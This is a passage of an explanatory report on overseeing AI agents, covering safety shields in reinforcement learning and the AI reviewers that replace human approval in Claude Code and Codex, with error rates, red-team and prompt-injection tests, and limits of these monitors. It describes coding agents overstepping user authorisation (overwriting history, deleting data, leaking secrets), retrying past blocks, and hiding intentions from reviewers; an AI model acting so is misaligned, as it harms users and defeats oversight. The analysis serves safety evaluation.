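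For environments small enough to record every state in a table, they also calculate how much experience is sufficient. In a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, reducing the error in one state to 0.003 with 95% confidence takes about 11 million tries of each action the agent is likely to choose there. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer tries may be enough in practice. But the count includes any action that leads into the acid, so an agent that learns its model only from its own experience may first have to cause the catastrophes that the intervention scheme was meant to prevent.

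One remedy is to design the shield to account for uncertainty in its probability estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses a range for each unknown probability and permits only behaviour that is safe for every value in the range. The paper proves that such a shield is safe in the true environment with high confidence, both during and after training. In its experiments, shields that used a single best estimate for each probability could violate the safety property. However, the proof requires the true probabilities to lie within the ranges, and ranges learned before the environment changes may not contain them afterwards.

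Another remedy is to keep updating the model with new data, though the data must arrive before the danger does. In most of the environments tested in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that updated its model allowed about as many violations as one with the true model.

### Shields in changed surroundings

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a small grid and then placed obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. A simple shield that replaced dangerous moves with "stop" kept it safe but left it stuck. With a shield that also used a one-step prediction to choose among the safe moves, the agent went around the obstacles and reached the goal.

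Neither shield allowed a collision, but both had a safety model that was correct for the changed grid. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because an obstacle that can move one square per step could be on any of 25 squares after three steps, more than half the squares in the experiment's grids. A shield that avoided all of them would leave the agent little room to move.

Other changes can't be observed directly. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose friction or gravity changes between episodes. The shield infers the new conditions from the robot's recent movements and adds a safety margin based on its past prediction errors. In the basic version, with 99 recorded errors and a 5% failure rate, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This margin covers the next error with 95% probability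 only if that error comes from the same distribution as the others. An adaptive version adjusts the margin as conditions change, and the resulting safety bound depends on how accurate the predictions are.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) reports the most detailed failure rates, for a simulated four-legged robot trained on five maps. Ten times a second, a safety filter checks the robot's proposed movement against the latest laser scan. It computes what would happen if the robot braked over the next four seconds, and adjusts the movement if the robot could not stop safely.

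The table gives the share of 500 episodes per map that ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall.

| New map | With SAFTER | Same learning algorithm, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, start and goal swapped | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Narrower passages | 11.4% | 79.2% |
| New obstacle shapes and sizes, tightest gaps | 38.6% | 82.6% |

On the training maps, the failure rate with the filter was 0.3%. The filter helped on every new map, but on the hardest one the robot still failed in more than a third of episodes. The mathematical proof that the filter is safe applies to a simplified robot whose filter works continuously. It does not cover the time between updates, obstacles hidden from the laser, sensor noise, or legs that fail to follow commands. Cinun and Hu do not break the failures down by cause, but narrow gaps between obstacles leave less room for such errors.

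### How shields compare with imitation

| | Learned overseer | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the catastrophe? | A human, case by case, by blocking actions | Designers, in advance, by writing a rule |
| What must they know about the environment? | Nothing in advance, but the training data must resemble later situations | How it responds to actions, from a simulator or an accurate model |
| What about harms beyond the look-ahead? | It can learn to block early if the human did | It misses them unless it has some further check |

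The Atari scheme needed only a human who could recognise danger, not a simulator, to build its overseer, but nobody could say in advance which situations the classifier would classify correctly. A shield's assumptions are explicit, so engineers can at least check them one by one.

Imitation may have an advantage with delayed harms. A human who knows that the belt leads to the acid will block the first step onto it, however long the belt is, and a classifier can learn from that decision. But humans also miss them, and the Atari experiments included no delayed harms.

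A shield can sometimes get the same benefit by accepting a path only if it ends somewhere the agent can remain safe forever. In the grid, every floor square qualifies because the robot can stay there, so looking one step ahead would be enough to keep it off the belt. Cinun and Hu use the same idea by requiring that the robot can brake to a safe stop. This approach works only where such a state exists and the designers can identify it.

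### When nobody can write the rule

Safe behavior can be hard to define even in simple games. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. In their first paper, Goodall and Belardinelli counted surfacing as safe only if the submarine had six divers, had almost no oxygen, or had at least one diver and was low on oxygen. In their longer paper, having any diver on board was enough. They wrote these two definitions within a year, and a shield would have enforced either one as written.

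For many real harms, nobody has a usable definition. Redwood Research's filter had to block story sentences that introduced an injury. People can recognise an injury when they read about it, but no formula over words captures every way to describe one. For such harms, a learned classifier may be the only automatic overseer available, even though it misses some of them.

The two approaches can also be combined. Goodall and Belardinelli's method needs only labels that mark states as safe or unsafe, which a human could supply. The human would then judge outcomes, which is often easier than judging the actions that lead to them. For example, a person who doesn't realise that a fast car has to brake now can still recognise a crash, and the world model could trace the crash back to the decision that caused it. However, the classifier that recognises crashes and the world model that predicts them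 would both have to work in situations missing from their training data.

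## Reviewers that replace human approval in deployed coding agents

A coding agent writes code on a developer's computer, runs commands there and sometimes accesses outside systems. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. These systems are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

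Both reviewers are general-purpose language models that follow written criteria, whereas the overseer in the Atari games was a classifier trained on one person's blocking decisions. The reviewers' error rates therefore don't test the 2017 scheme directly, but they do show how well a model can stand in for a human when the possible situations are too varied to list.

### What the reviewers look at

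Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the user can normally undo such edits. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions or sending internal data outside. They also explain how to judge what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

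The right verdict therefore depends on the conversation as well as the action. Deleting old files may be what one user asked for but a disaster for another. In Pong, by contrast, moving the paddle into the forbidden zone was a catastrophe in every game.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on real dangerous actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

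The Codex agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit chosen folders and run local commands without asking. It normally needs the user's approval to go beyond the sandbox, for example to use the network. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides on these requests instead. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

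### Anthropic's two stages

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input before deciding.

Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what an employee had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside.

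| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can lift a block but never add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. By these figures, it lifted about 95% of the needless blocks and 11% of the correct ones. That is a good tradeoff for someone who wants to get work done, because needless blocks fall from 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions. But it makes outcomes that are unacceptable even once more likely, just as raising the threshold for blocking would, because more of the actions that should be blocked get through.

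The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% would be 3.4 cases, so it can't be a simple count. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.)

The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of dangerous actions, but they leave out any that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

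In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to the action. Asking the agent to tidy up some proposed code changes, for example, is not by itself consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

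After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but an agent that proposed a dangerous action can also try again. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that kept proposing dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, would have a 43% chance of succeeding before the third block (1 − 0.83³). The risk is lower if the agent really does look for a safer path.

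### OpenAI's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, users would have received 720 approval requests instead of three.

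These numbers measure convenience, not how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, because nobody reports checking them. The same problem affects a separate test, in which Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If some of those users clicked "approve" without reading, Auto-review was sometimes wrong to agree with them, and some of its disagreements were improvements.

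Trębacz and colleagues tested safety mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous ones are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that the agent reads, across three kinds of attack. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

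If the seven denials were all correct and the 90.3% rate applied to real actions, Auto-review would let through about 75 dangerous actions in every million. The real number could be much higher or lower, since both assumptions are guesses. Someone also has to think of a danger before writing a synthetic case for it, so synthetic cases are least informative about dangers nobody has anticipated.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

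On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in the terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change by arguing that auto mode's classifier was at least as safe as an average user. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the prompts by hand.

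The main evidence is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It tested whether people notice a known danger, which the 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic published in March does not show. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

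| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

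Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers protecting their employer's database might pay more attention. The experiment therefore supports the claim about people who click through prompts, but it does not show that auto mode beats a careful expert. Anthropic itself said in its March post that the switch was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

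People who carefully check every action may be uncommon. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off. A classifier with an 11% or 17% miss rate is a large improvement over no review at all.

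Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. It found severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, severe harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

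### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic paid two outside groups to attack auto mode. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

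On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

The other group, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

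Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or less than one in 720, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attempts also repeat 72 scenarios, so they are not 720 independent tests. If each scenario counts once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate in similar scenarios, instead of 0.4%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

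*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), which Anthropic did not commission, reports much worse results. In April, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs. Nobody was attacking the system, but most of the requests left part of the target or scope open. The agent attempted 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

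In 51 of those 115 cases, the classifier never saw the action, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without review. The classifier allowed the other 64, which were 70% of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it reviewed.

Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they tested only one agent on four kinds of task. Another AI model judged which actions were unauthorised, though a human checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

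The gap between 17% and 70% still shows that a miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the mix of situations it reviews. A user whose requests resemble those in the April test can't rely on a rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. They replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so the experiment tested auto mode's design rather than the product. The run without approval also used different agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

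A cleaner comparison kept Claude Code and the reviewing model the same but gave the reviewer a report of what each command had done in a trial run. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Like a shield, this reviewer judges a command by its consequences rather than its text. Wu and colleagues built the reviewer and so had an interest in its success, but even by their own figures one task in ten still ended in harm.

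### Why a better reviewer is not a guarantee

A model can outperform a tired person simply by applying the same criteria to the hundredth request as to the first. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so any reviewer with a lower miss rate would have beaten them. Beating them is not enough to guarantee that no serious failures occur, because a guarantee has to meet an absolute standard. Auto mode missed 11%. At that rate, if the misses were independent, an agent that proposed 20 dangerous commands would have a 90% chance of having at least one approved.

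The misses may not be independent, because the same model reviews many users' sessions. If it misjudges some kind of action, it will probably do so wherever that action comes up, whereas one person's lapse affects only one session. Keeping the testers as a second check would have helped very little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The developers also cannot easily show that the miss rate is very low. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 real dangerous actions without a miss to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and Anthropic had 52. They can add synthetic cases to reach that number, but the result then applies to real dangerous actions only if the synthetic ones resemble them.

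Ordinary use won't necessarily reveal the failures either, because the log shows an approval whether the allowed action was safe or dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production, including how often the agent asks for approval, how often the reviewer refuses and how often users overrule it. None of these measures how often the reviewer allows a dangerous action. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session records at Gusto, a software company, contained a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a denial may be a false alarm, and the number of denials doesn't show how many dangerous actions the classifier allowed.

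Both companies say their systems do not guarantee against failures. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own red-teaming found cases in which Auto-review wrongly approved commands. They are working on fixes, but do not expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees". They add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic writes that auto mode relies on classification and "therefore does not eliminate risk".

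The sandbox around Codex offers firmer protection because it blocks network access whether or not any model recognises a danger. This protection holds only where the sandbox works correctly and the reviewer has not granted an exception. Anthropic has added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that its classifier should never approve even if the user asks. For these actions, the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which caused most of the misses Anthropic examined, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

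For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Some customers already do, including an engineer at Gusto who switches to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. People may be more attentive when they make a few important decisions than when they answer hundreds of prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so asking people less often may not be enough to make them reliable.
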